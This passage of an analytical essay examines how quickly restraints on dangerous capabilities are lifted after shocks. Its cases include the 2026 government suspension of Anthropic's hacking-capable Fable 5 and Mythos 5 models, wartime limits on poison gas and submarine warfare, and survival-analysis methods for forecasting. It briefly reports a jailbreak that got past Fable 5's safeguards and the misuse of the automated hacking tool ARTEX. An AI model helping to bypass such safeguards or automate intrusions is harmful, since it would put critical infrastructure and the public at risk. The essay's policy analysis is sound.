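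In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Stamos said Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, which is code demonstrating that a flaw is real, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete attack that ran by itself. Security teams need proofs of concept to understand and fix flaws, although attackers can build on them. Some of the people affected also worried about staffing. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government in *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that rules based on nationality could divide security teams, which often include foreigners, and slow patching.

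Anthropic's tests supported the signatories' letter. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and many signatories wanted the model back for their own work. But the government gave no details of its concern in its own letter, so outsiders had no competing evidence.

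Officials still had reasonable grounds for alarm. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using the strongest hacking tool available. Anthropic thought somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. An official who saw one gap three days after the launch could sensibly worry about larger ones. But that would have been a reason to pause Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans. It does not explain why vetted foreign partners lost Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept safe mainly by choosing its users carefully. Fear of Chinese access explains the focus on nationality better, though the order applied the same restriction to hospitals in allied countries as to Chinese spies.

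### The terms of return

The Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return first. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that a letter from Lutnick on 26 June allowed Anthropic to restore it to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic said these partners were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. At that point, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still discussing access for other partners, including foreign ones.

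Wingrove and Metz could not establish exactly what the government had demanded, but Anthropic published an account of its response. It worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. This partly confirmed a warning from Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

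Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for government research. Part of this was already its practice, since it had been letting the government test its models for nearly two years. But the executive order had only invited developers to share models early, and Anthropic was now committed to doing so.

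The dispute also affected OpenAI, which received no order but limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners on 26 June at the administration's request. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI objected to this becoming the normal procedure because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

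On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted hacking campaigns had targeted governments, police forces and other critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that CISA had already responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI gave no count of incidents, so we can't tell from its warning how common these attacks had become.

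The FBI's warning centred on ARTEX, a free tool that uses AI to test networks for weaknesses. Its developers released it in July, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, but the tool automates the work from exploring a network to stealing data. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Researchers who searched the internet for its control panels between 1 June and 24 November found 8,427, and 90 percent first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but removing the original did not stop ARTEX from spreading. Anthropic, by contrast, had been able to switch off Fable 5 everywhere because it ran the model for its customers.

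Defenders' access to Mythos did widen around the time of these attacks. In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 through other companies' security products, which keep users from giving the model instructions directly. It also offered $35 million of free use to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cyber response team. On 6 October it opened applications for three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

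- Defense Access, for work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks, is open to individuals. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access, for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, has a target of two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, has no target, because Anthropic examines each applicant in depth with the US government.

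Anthropic had planned most of the October expansion earlier, although it looks like an emergency response. The company mentioned a verification programme in April, proposed in June using it to offer many more organisations Mythos-class abilities, and said in August that Mythos would come in the next phase. The expansion also came more than a month before the FBI's first alert about ARTEX, on 13 November. The attacks may have made the work more urgent, but Anthropic did not present the expansion as a response to them.

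The published government response consisted mainly of warnings and advice. According to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), the FBI recommended using systems that contain intrusions automatically and having a person approve payments. Neither measure would give defenders access to a stronger model.

### Which way did alarm push access?

| Change in access | Clock starts | Date | Elapsed |
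|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing grows from about 50 organisations to 200 | Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | 2 June | 56 days |
| Public gets Fable 5, with hacking work blocked | 7 April | 9 June | 63 days |
| CISA gets Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 10 June | About 9 weeks |
| Government order closes both new models | Fable 5 released, 9 June | 12 June | 3 days |
| Mythos 5 returns to some US organisations | Order, 12 June | Permission on 26 June | 14 days |
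| Fable 5 returns worldwide | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
| Individual defenders can apply for Mythos | 7 April | 6 October | 182 days |
| Public gets Mythos-level hacking ability | 7 April | Not by 5 December | More than 242 days |

Fear of AI-assisted attacks led to wider access and then to tighter restrictions within ten days. Anthropic quadrupled the number of Glasswing organisations on 2 June because hospitals and water companies lacked defences. On 12 June, officials ordered it to withdraw the new models because a foreign attacker might get past the filters. Withdrawing the models was quicker than releasing them, partly because Anthropic could do it as soon as it received the order, whereas it had spent weeks building and testing safeguards before the release.

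Officials were evidently more concerned about who would use a model than about how dangerous it was. They let Mythos 5 return first, for a few American defenders, even though it was much more dangerous than Fable 5, which they kept from everyone for several more days. This concern about users also fits Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which in late autumn still described the newest version as available only to vetted users.

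As of 5 December, the autumn attacks had not led to another closure, and Anthropic was still accepting applications from defenders. From 15 December, even defenders at the lowest level will need stronger protection against stolen passwords.

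## Why do some restraints fall within hours and others last a whole war?

The clearest difference between restraints that fell quickly and those that lasted is whether leaders feared how an enemy would respond. On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after Japanese aircraft began bombing Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered its submarines to sink Japanese merchant ships without warning, though US treaties forbade this. Throughout the same war, the main powers held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Between the wars, governments had condemned both ways of fighting, and their armed forces thought both would work. Fear of the enemy's response also helps explain why Israel relaxed its limit on civilian deaths on the day Hamas attacked, while President Biden took two years to send Ukraine the longest-range missiles he gave it. Advance planning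 also mattered, but there are too few cases to measure its effect separately.

### A year of preparation for one order

Navies had written "cruiser rules" for surface warships, which could stop a merchant ship, search it for war supplies, and then seize or sink it after providing for the safety of the people on board. Submarines could hardly follow these rules because they had few sailors to spare for a boarding party, and a single gun on a merchant ship could sink a surfaced submarine. After the First World War, the United States still signed treaties that held submarines to the rules. In 1935 Hyman Rickover, then a lieutenant commander, predicted that navies would ignore the rules because they protected armed merchant ships as well as unarmed ones.

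HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the submariner Joel Holwitt, describes how the US Navy prepared to abandon its limits on attacking merchant ships. A war plan of December 1940 let two fleet commanders close areas of sea to merchant ships and capture any that entered, but not sink them. In February 1941 Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, told the commander in Asia, Thomas Hart, to assume that Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in those areas, so crews could treat every ship there as an enemy. By September Stark and his chief planner, Richmond Kelly Turner, had decided to permit unrestricted attacks as soon as war began, without waiting for Japan to break the law first. Stark told Hart of the decision on 27 November and sent the order at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December.

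StrategyPage's *Book Review* credits Holwitt with refuting the common view that the Navy adopted this policy only because of Pearl Harbor. The attack set the date, but Stark and Turner had decided on the policy months earlier. The permission delay was four and a half hours measured from the attack, or about a year measured from the first plan.

Very few people had to agree to lift this restraint. Holwitt found no document showing that Stark and Turner consulted the navy secretary or President Roosevelt, and concluded that they bypassed civilian control. HistoryNet's reviewer is less sure, because Roosevelt followed even small naval matters and liked to be able to deny what he knew.

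### The gas that stayed in storage

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific*, countries could join with reservations that let them use gas in retaliation or against states outside the treaty. The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. The American government therefore kept to the gas ban for the whole war without being legally bound by it, yet it dropped the other rule, which was binding, within hours. Legal force cannot explain why one restraint lasted longer than the other.

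Armies had several opportunities to start a gas war during the Second World War. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) describes how Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło in 1939 killed German soldiers with mustard gas. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the gas. The Allies tried to hide what had happened. At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied gas store, sending gas towards the German lines, but the German commander accepted his opponent's word that it was an accident.

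The limits on submarine attacks broke down after a similar mistake. On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the British passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people, although Hitler had ordered submarine captains to obey the rules. Britain called the attack deliberate and took defensive measures, and German submariners then cited those measures to argue for unrestricted attacks. By October 1939 Germany was largely ignoring the rules against British ships.

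The restraint on gas had a major exception. Japan used gas against Chinese soldiers and civilians but was careful not to use it against American or British troops, according to a reference work from ABC-CLIO. Schmidt argues in *Preparing for Poison Warfare* that historians have not fully acknowledged how close the Allies came to using gas. In 1945 General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, proposed using it against the Japanese. The war ended that August, so the American restraint is a censored case, meaning we can't know how much longer it would have lasted.

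### Did fear of retaliation stop them?

If armies avoid gas because they fear retaliation, we would expect them to use it only against enemies who cannot retaliate in kind. Japan's behaviour fits this pattern well. ABC-CLIO attributes Germany's restraint mostly to Hitler's advisers, who were certain that Britain and the United States had similar weapons. When reports in 1942 left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, the British Army preferred to ignore them, because retaliating might have brought gas attacks on India.

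*Norms and Deterrence*, by the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, lists wars in which fear of retaliation does not explain the restraint. The Americans in Korea and Vietnam, the French in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviets in Afghanistan did not use lethal gas, even though they faced no threat of gas in return. American forces did use tear gas in Vietnam. The United States also held back gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been extremely effective. The paper overstates the case in saying that Japan posed no threat of retaliation, since Japan had gas, but by 1945 Japan could hardly have reached an American city.

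They also ask why armies would fear gas more than other terrible weapons. Britain and Germany could each retaliate for air raids on their cities, but this did not prevent the raids. Part of the answer may be that "fear of retaliation" combines the harm retaliation would do with the credibility of the threat. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on why states have not used nuclear weapons, criticises earlier research for merging the two. To the British in India in 1942, Japanese gas attacks seemed both likely and very harmful. Such attacks would have done much less harm to the Americans in 1945.

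### What the armed forces wanted

Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* argues that fierce enemies kept some limits and not others because armed forces develop settled beliefs about the right way to fight. They prepare for methods that fit those beliefs and treat an enemy's mistake as a reason to use them, but play down the same kind of mistake when a method does not fit.

German submarine crews had trained to attack trade and not to miss opportunities, which helps explain the sinking of the *Athenia*. Gas suited neither the British nor the German army. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and the artillerymen in charge of developing it seemed more interested in their horses. German generals relied on fast armoured advances, which gas would have slowed by burdening their supply lines. The Royal Air Force could have dropped gas, but its leaders did not want it to take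 space from explosives and incendiaries. Legro's best evidence is from 1944, when India was no longer at risk and the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept that Japan had used gas.

The US Navy's behaviour is consistent with this theory, since its war college had independently concluded that the submarine rules were impractical. But Japan is a serious problem for the theory, because the same army used gas against one enemy and avoided using it against others. Its general beliefs about how to fight therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Marshall's proposal also shows that the head of an army that had not used gas could want to start. Another weakness is that outsiders can most easily identify a military's culture after seeing what the military did.

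### A taboo with accidental origins

Price and Tannenwald argue that using gas had become a mark of uncivilised conduct, partly through luck. In 1899 governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed them, and delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, the chemical industry and advocates of gas warfare exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and keep their departments from being closed. This frightened the public and led to new efforts to ban gas.

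A taboo should hold even without a threat of retaliation, and countries that break it are likely to try to hide it. Iraq, for example, used gas against Iran in the 1980s but admitted it only in the last year of the war. A taboo should also strengthen with time. BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* describes Price's view that the longer countries left gas unused, the more people believed that nobody should ever use it. Price and Tannenwald add that the stigma kept armies from making gas a standard weapon, so the taboo was partly why they were unprepared to use it.

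The submarine order shows the limits of this explanation. People had also reviled attacks on merchant ships, and governments had reaffirmed the ban on them in 1936, but the US Navy abandoned the ban on the first day of war. Price and Tannenwald recognise an exception to the gas taboo for enemies whom the attacker regards as uncivilised, which helps explain Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. But with that exception, the taboo should have given Japanese soldiers little protection in 1945. American troops were already burning them alive in caves with flamethrowers, as Legro notes, though some people thought using gas for the same task would be illegitimate.

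Marshall may have been willing to break the taboo because he felt a competing duty, presumably to save American lives. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) uses Marshall's proposal to argue that a taboo can stop restraining individuals when it conflicts with another norm.

### Was gas simply not useful?

A simpler explanation is that gas did not work well enough. Its effect depends on the wind, it is awkward to transport, and soldiers can protect themselves with masks. If so, we would expect armies to use it mainly against people without protection, and many of its victims in China and Ethiopia probably had none.

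Price and Tannenwald reply that armed forces often judged gas useful. A British review in 1939 expected chemical troops to play a larger part in the next war than in the last. General Ochsner, the head of Germany's chemical forces, argued that an attacker who chose when and where to use gas could gain an advantage even over an equally prepared enemy. Low usefulness also cannot explain why American troops did not use gas in the Pacific, where it would have been useful against enemy soldiers in caves.

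These explanations can all be partly right. *Chemical Warfare* (Brown, 1968) had already identified political, military, economic and psychological restraints on American gas policy, each varying in strength. Fear of retaliation seems to have mattered most between Britain and Germany, since each had gas and could easily reach the other's cities. In the Pacific, stigma and a lack of preparation probably mattered more. Neither did much to protect Japanese merchant ships. The U.S. Navy had a plan ready, and Japan, as an island country at war, depended heavily on its shipping and could do less damage by attacking American trade.

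### Seven factors to compare

The wartime cases suggest seven things to look for in any restraint:

- Usefulness against this particular shock, as decision-makers see it at the time. By this test hydroxychloroquine was useful in March 2020, although it later proved not to work.
- Fear of the other side's response. This includes retaliation and, if the capability might spread, misuse by attackers.
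- The number of people or institutions that must agree.
- Plans and stocks made ready beforehand. This is also the easiest way to see what an organisation wanted before the shock.
- An emergency clause that already says when the restraint may end.
- Other suppliers, who can make one party's refusal pointless.
- Visibility of breaches. A secret breach avoids protest but can also make a restraint look stronger than it is.

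The table shows how twelve cases score on these factors. Most delays are measured from the shock or a rival's release. The others are measured from the declaration for tests, the vaccine's first effectiveness result, the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, and the announcement of Mythos Preview. A dash means a factor does not apply, usually because an army already had its own weapons. The scores are judgements, and someone else might score several cases differently.

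| Case | Time to decision | Useful? | Response feared? | Who must agree | Ready? | Emergency clause? | Other suppliers? | Breach visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US submarines, 1941 | About 4½ hours | Yes | Little | Few | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Israel's limit on civilian deaths, 2023 | Hours | Yes | Little | Few | Yes | Not known | – | Much later |
| German anti-tank weapons for Ukraine, 2022 | 2 days | Yes | Some | Few | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
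| GPS error, 1990 | 8 days | Yes | Little | Few | Yes | Not known | No | Yes |
| US laboratories' own COVID-19 tests, 2020 | 25 days | Yes | No | Few | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Pfizer vaccine, 2020 | 32 days | Yes | No | Few | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google's chatbot, 2022–23 | At most 68 days | Yes | No | Few | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |
| 300-kilometre ATACMS for Ukraine | 747 days | Yes | Strongly | Few | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
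| Gas between the main powers, 1939–45 | Held all war | Disputed | Strongly | Few | Partly | Yes | – | Yes |
| Ukraine's ban on full autonomy | More than 57 months | Partly | Little | Unclear | No | Unclear | – | Rarely |
| Anthropic's two limits, 2026 | More than 7 months | Doubtful | Little | Few | Partly | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Public access to Mythos-level hacking, 2026 | More than 242 days | Yes, for attackers too | Strongly | Few | Yes | No | Expected | Yes |

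The table leaves out the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 and the decisions to sell Nvidia chips to China, because no single shock led to them. It also leaves out the mask bans, because they added a restraint.

### What separates fast from slow?

Fear of the other side's response best distinguishes the restraints that lasted from those that fell quickly. It was weak or absent in the six cases that ended within five weeks, except for some worry in Germany. Measures against a virus carried no risk of retaliation. Fear was strong in three of the five slowest cases: gas, ATACMS and Mythos. The other two restraints lasted because Ukraine lacked a reliable fully autonomous weapon for most of the war, and because Anthropic was defending its own principles against a customer that could buy elsewhere.

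Preparation seems necessary for a very fast decision but does not guarantee one. Stark had his policy ready, Israel had aircraft and bombs, and the German army had missiles in stock. But Mythos was also finished and running, and Anthropic still kept it from the public. The table may make preparation look more important than it is, since a capability must already work to count as held back.

How fast a restraint falls probably depends more on what its emergency clause requires before anyone can use it than on whether it has one. The United States and Germany both acted within two days without a clause, while the gas restraint had one and lasted the whole war. That clause covered retaliation, so a government that wanted to avoid a gas war had a reason not to call an accident an attack. Medical law gives officials a broader power to act when they judge that a product may help.

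Usefulness varies too little across cases to test its effect properly, because few people press for permission to use something they think is useless. But the pressure to lift a restraint is weaker where a substitute exists, as with last-mile guidance in Ukraine, or where another rule would cause much the same delay, as with human challenge trials.

### What twelve cases cannot settle

A few officials or executives could end nearly every restraint in the table, so we can't tell from it whether requiring more people to agree would make restraints last longer. The deadlock over large drones in the Missile Technology Control Regime suggests that it might. But the United States got around that deadlock by acting alone, so requiring many parties to agree helps only if none of them can act without the others.

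It is also unclear how competition from other suppliers affects whether a company keeps its restraints. Google gave way when it was losing a market to a competitor. Anthropic, which objected to two particular uses, did not give way. Two companies are too few to show whether the type of pressure, the type of limit or the people in charge made the difference.

Publicity probably protects a restraint only if someone is willing to punish the violator. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) observes that a gas attack in Syria moved the United States and others to act when more than 100,000 casualties had not. But Stark ordered a campaign against merchant ships even though he could not have hidden it.

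The table's twelve cases are too few to separate the effects of seven factors, which would produce 128 combinations even if each had only two values. Several factors also occur together. The medical cases have an emergency clause and no enemy, so their speed could come from either. Each AI company could change its limits on its own, and all of them had competitors. The scoring is also biased, because anyone who knows how a case ended may find it easier to see fear in the slow cases and preparation in the fast ones.

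Britain's bombing of Berlin in 1940, which is not in the table, helps separate the effects of fear and preparation. In May, Winston Churchill had opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany was stronger in the air. But the Royal Air Force had spent two decades preparing for such a campaign and was pressing for permission. In August, German aircraft bombed London by accident, and British bombers attacked Berlin the following night. The air force's belief in its plan apparently outweighed a well-founded fear of retaliation, although Britain may also have thought it had less to lose once its own capital had been bombed.

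## How can a forecaster estimate deployment after a shock?

The twelve cases give a rough base rate for how often and how soon restraints have ended. Seven of the restraints ended within ten weeks, and only one of the other five had ended by the close of observation. A forecaster can turn these counts into probabilities with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to measure how long patients live after treatment. The arithmetic is fairly easy, and most mistakes come from vague questions and badly chosen cases.

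### What counts as relaxation?

A forecaster first has to define the restraint, the shock from which time is measured, the event that counts as relaxation, and the date observation ends. For Ukraine, if relaxation means an official decision to permit routine use of fully autonomous weapons, the ban on them is a censored case because it was still in force 57 months after the invasion. If any test counts as relaxation, the delay is about 28 months, assuming the claimed 2024 test took place.

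A forecaster also has to check that the restraint exists. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that the United States has no rule requiring a human in the loop, although officials and experts often cite one. A forecasting question about when the Pentagon will drop that rule could not be resolved.

A definition like this cost traders money in June 2026. On Kalshi, an American prediction market, a contract pays one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 61 cents implies roughly a 61 percent chance. Traders were betting on when Anthropic would release Mythos to the public. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners. *Fortune* covered this in an article titled *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), but Kalshi's contract required a model named Mythos. According to Octagon AI's *When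 will Anthropic release Mythos?* (2026), the price for a release before 15 June fell from 61 cents to 1 cent that day.

Polymarket, a competitor of Kalshi, accepted any model that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class", according to the rules in Struct's *Will Claude Mythos be released on June 22?*. Its contract for a release by 9 June stood at 100 percent, according to Struct's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 15, 2026?*. So the same announcement counted as a release on Polymarket but not on Kalshi. Neither contract measured the held-back capability, Mythos-level hacking. Polymarket's rules were met while Fable 5's filters still blocked that capability, and a public model named Mythos with the same filters would meet Kalshi's.

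### A rate from counts

The simplest estimate of the hazard rate is the number of relaxations divided by the total time at risk. A restraint is at risk from the shock until it is relaxed or observation ends. The total is measured in case-months, so two restraints that each hold for six months contribute twelve.

Here is an invented example. Ten restraints face a shock, seven of them give way, and together they spend 40 months at risk. The hazard rate is 7 ÷ 40 = 0.175 a month. If that rate stays constant, the chance that a restraint has fallen by month *t* is

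1 − exp(−0.175*t*)

This gives 41 percent within three months and 88 percent within twelve. Multiplying 0.175 by twelve would give 2.1, which cannot be a probability. The exponential stays below 1 because only the restraints still in force can end, and fewer remain each month.

Leaving out the censored cases can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose the three restraints that held account for 30 of the 40 months. Without them, the rate is seven relaxations divided by ten months, or 0.7 a month, which implies an 88 percent chance of relaxation within three months instead of 41 percent.

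Seven events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95 percent interval for the rate runs from about 0.07 to 0.36 a month, which puts the three-month chance between 19 and 66 percent. A forecaster who reports only the 41 percent overstates the precision of the estimate.

### When the rate itself falls

A constant rate fits the real cases badly. The twelve restraints spent about 173 months at risk, counting six years for poison gas, and eight of them fell, a rate of 0.046 a month. At that rate, 13 percent would fall within three months, but 58 percent did. About 93 percent would fall by month 57, but the true figure is probably closer to 72 percent. Poison gas and Ukraine's ban account for three quarters of the time at risk, so they pull the average rate far below the rate in the first weeks.

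The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of restraints still in place over time, without assuming that they fall at a constant rate. Each time a restraint falls, the forecaster divides the number still in place by the number under observation just before, then multiplies the previous share by the result. A censored case stays in the count until its observation ends, then drops out without lowering the curve.

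| Days since the clock started | Under observation just before | What happened | Share still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 12 | US submarine rules and Israel's limit fall | 83% |
| 2 | 10 | Germany sends weapons | 75% |
| 8 | 9 | GPS error stops | 67% |
| 25 | 8 | FDA lets laboratories use their own tests | 58% |
| 32 | 7 | FDA authorizes the Pfizer vaccine | 50% |
| 68 at most | 6 | Google announces Bard | 42% |
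| 213 and 242 | 5 | Observation ends for Anthropic's two limits and for Mythos | 42% |
| 747 | 3 | United States sends long-range ATACMS | 28% |
| About 1,734 and 2,190 | 2 | Observation ends for Ukraine's ban and for gas | 28% |

The drop at day 747 is large because only three restraints were still under observation. With only twelve restraints in total, even the 42 percent estimate at day 68 has an uncertainty range of roughly 15 to 70 percent. The day counts also start from different kinds of event, so the curve is only a loose guide to other restraints.

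Still, the hazard clearly falls over time. In the first three months it was about 0.36 a month, with seven relaxations in 19 case-months. After that there was one relaxation in about 154 case-months, or 0.0065 a month, less than a fiftieth of the earlier rate. At the later rate, a restraint that has already lasted three months has about an 8 percent chance of being relaxed in the next year. Because that estimate rests on a single relaxation, the data are compatible with a chance anywhere from under 1 percent to 35 percent.

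The fall has two possible explanations. The restraints may have differed in strength from the start, so the weak ones ended first and the strong ones remained. Or each restraint may have grown stronger the longer it lasted, as Price argues happened with poison gas. Either way, a new event can reverse the fall. The refusal to send long-range ATACMS had lasted about two years when Russia's use of North Korean missiles helped change President Biden's mind. If something changes the reasons for a restraint, treating it as new is safer than relying on the low rate for long-lasting ones.

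The curve also assumes that cases leave observation for reasons unrelated to how close their restraints were to ending. The gas case may break this assumption, since the war ended in the same year that General Marshall proposed using gas against Japan.

### Shock, permission, use

The hazard rate applies only once a shock has happened, and permission does not guarantee use. A forecast of deployment therefore has three stages:

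P(deployment) = P(shock) × P(permission, given the shock) × P(use, given the shock and permission)

If the three stages have invented probabilities of 20, 40 and 50 percent, the chance of deployment is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 4 percent. All three stages need the same deadline. If the question closes in December and the shock comes in November, officials have only weeks to decide.

This multiplication is correct only if each probability is conditional on the stages before it. People often estimate the stages as if they were independent, which can make the answer badly wrong. Suppose half of all shocks are severe. After a severe shock, permission has a 70 percent chance, and the capability has an 80 percent chance of being in demand and ready for use. After a mild one, the figures are 10 and 20 percent. Averaged over all shocks, these are the same 40 and 50 percent as before. But permission mostly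 follows severe shocks, when use is also likely, so the true chance of deployment is 5.8 percent. The right figure for the last stage is 72.5 percent, not 50 percent, because it must be conditional on permission having been granted.

The formula also leaves out restraints that end without a shock, as the GPS error did in 2000 and the AI companies' bans on military work did later. In the example, the chance of no shock is 80 percent. If erosion of the restraint or competition still led to permission in a tenth of those cases, and use followed half the time, the forecast would rise by 4 percentage points, doubling it.

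Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, made a two-stage estimate for Kalshi's Mythos contract. Hari put the chance that Anthropic would launch another Mythos-class model before 1 January 2027 at 85 percent, and guessed that the public version would carry the Mythos name in one launch out of four. Multiplying the two gives about 21 percent, within the 15 to 24 percent that traders were quoting at the start of September. The naming guess is weaker because there had been only two such launches by then, in June and September. Anthropic called the public model Fable both times. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a short record, also gives one in four, but it relies on the same two launches.

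For the first stage, a forecaster can sometimes use an existing estimate. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reports forecasts from December 2025 that give a 3 percent chance of Russia invading Estonia before April 2027, and 2 percent each for Latvia and Lithuania. The chance of Russia invading at least one of them is the sum, 7 percent, only if it would never invade more than one. If it would invade all three or none, the chance is only 2 or 3 percent.

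The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of such an event by the end of 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 16 percent chance by 2031. Respondents most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by military systems. The cause matters for the second stage because a cyberattack may lead officials to restrict AI rather than release it.

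### Cases that nobody lists

Historians and journalists write about restraints that broke, so the twelve cases may leave out restraints that held. If they left out twelve that all held for a year, the share that broke within three months would be 29 percent instead of 58. A forecaster can avoid this bias by choosing the shock first, listing every relevant restraint in force that day, and only then finding out what happened to each.

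Such a list would probably include the policy that keeps AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still in force, even though armed forces increasingly use AI in systems that warn of attacks and advise commanders. The policy has survived the wars in Ukraine and Iran. But it deserves less weight than a restraint that generals were trying to remove, since there is little sign that anyone in charge wanted to hand the launch decision to AI.

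People also tend to decide what counts as a shock after seeing what followed. Someone who labelled the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 a shock because access to Mythos widened that October would record a very quick relaxation, even though Anthropic had planned most of the expansion earlier. Setting a threshold in advance, such as the survey's 50 deaths or $100 billion, prevents this.

Secret use biases the estimate the other way, making restraints look stronger than they are. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. When a date is this uncertain, it is best to calculate the rate twice. For example, if Ukraine's claimed 2024 test counts as relaxation, the overall rate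 for the twelve cases rises by about a third, from 0.046 to 0.063 a month.

Medicine may be a poor guide to software. Leaving out the two medical cases hardly changes the timing of permission, since half of the remaining ten restraints still fell within three months. But fielding and scaling differ, because factories must make each dose of a vaccine, while anyone can copy a program at once. If a company releases a model's weights, the last stage of the forecast is close to certain and takes almost no time. A model that runs only on the company's computers still needs enough chips to serve its new users. Reversal also differs, because nobody can recall copies of a program that thousands of people have downloaded.

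### What existing forecasts imply

Seventeen people answered a 2025 question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when a member of the G-20 group of large economies will field a lethal weapon that attacks without a human in the loop. The median estimate was May 2031, with a quarter of the probability before late April 2029 and a quarter after July 2037.

That forecast looks very late, because Just Security reports that Russia, a G-20 member, deployed the V2U in February 2025, three months before the question opened. The forecasters may not have known about the V2U, or they may have doubted evidence from Ukrainian intelligence. They may also have been predicting when a government would admit to having such a weapon. The forecast is more useful for estimating when a government will acknowledge such a weapon than when one will first use it.

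A forecaster can convert a forecast given in quartiles into hazard rates. In this small crowd's forecast, the chance that the event has not happened falls from 75 to 50 percent between April 2029 and May 2031, a hazard of about 0.20 a year. It then falls to 25 percent by July 2037, a hazard of about 0.11 a year, so this crowd also expects the hazard to fall over time.

On Manifold, where people bet play money, the market *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* put the chance at 11 percent, but very few people had traded on it. A strike counts even if a person was watching but did not step in before the AI attacked. The system must use the kind of AI behind chatbots, so a drone with ordinary image recognition would probably not qualify.

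Other forecasts cover new restraints by governments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034 that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. These figures imply a nearly constant hazard of 0.17 to 0.20 a year from 2028. The American order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, came just after the survey closed, and it did not count because the model was already public. Some respondents who expected a late date argued that companies' voluntary restraint substitutes for government action. If they are right, the end of a voluntary restraint would make a legal one more likely, so forecasters should not treat the two as independent.

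Forecasters doubt that companies will volunteer much more. The Metaculus question *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* stood at 10 percent with 96 forecasters, and its page lists highly visible incidents among the factors that would raise the chance. On another question, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the United States would sign a treaty before 2031 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

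### Early signs

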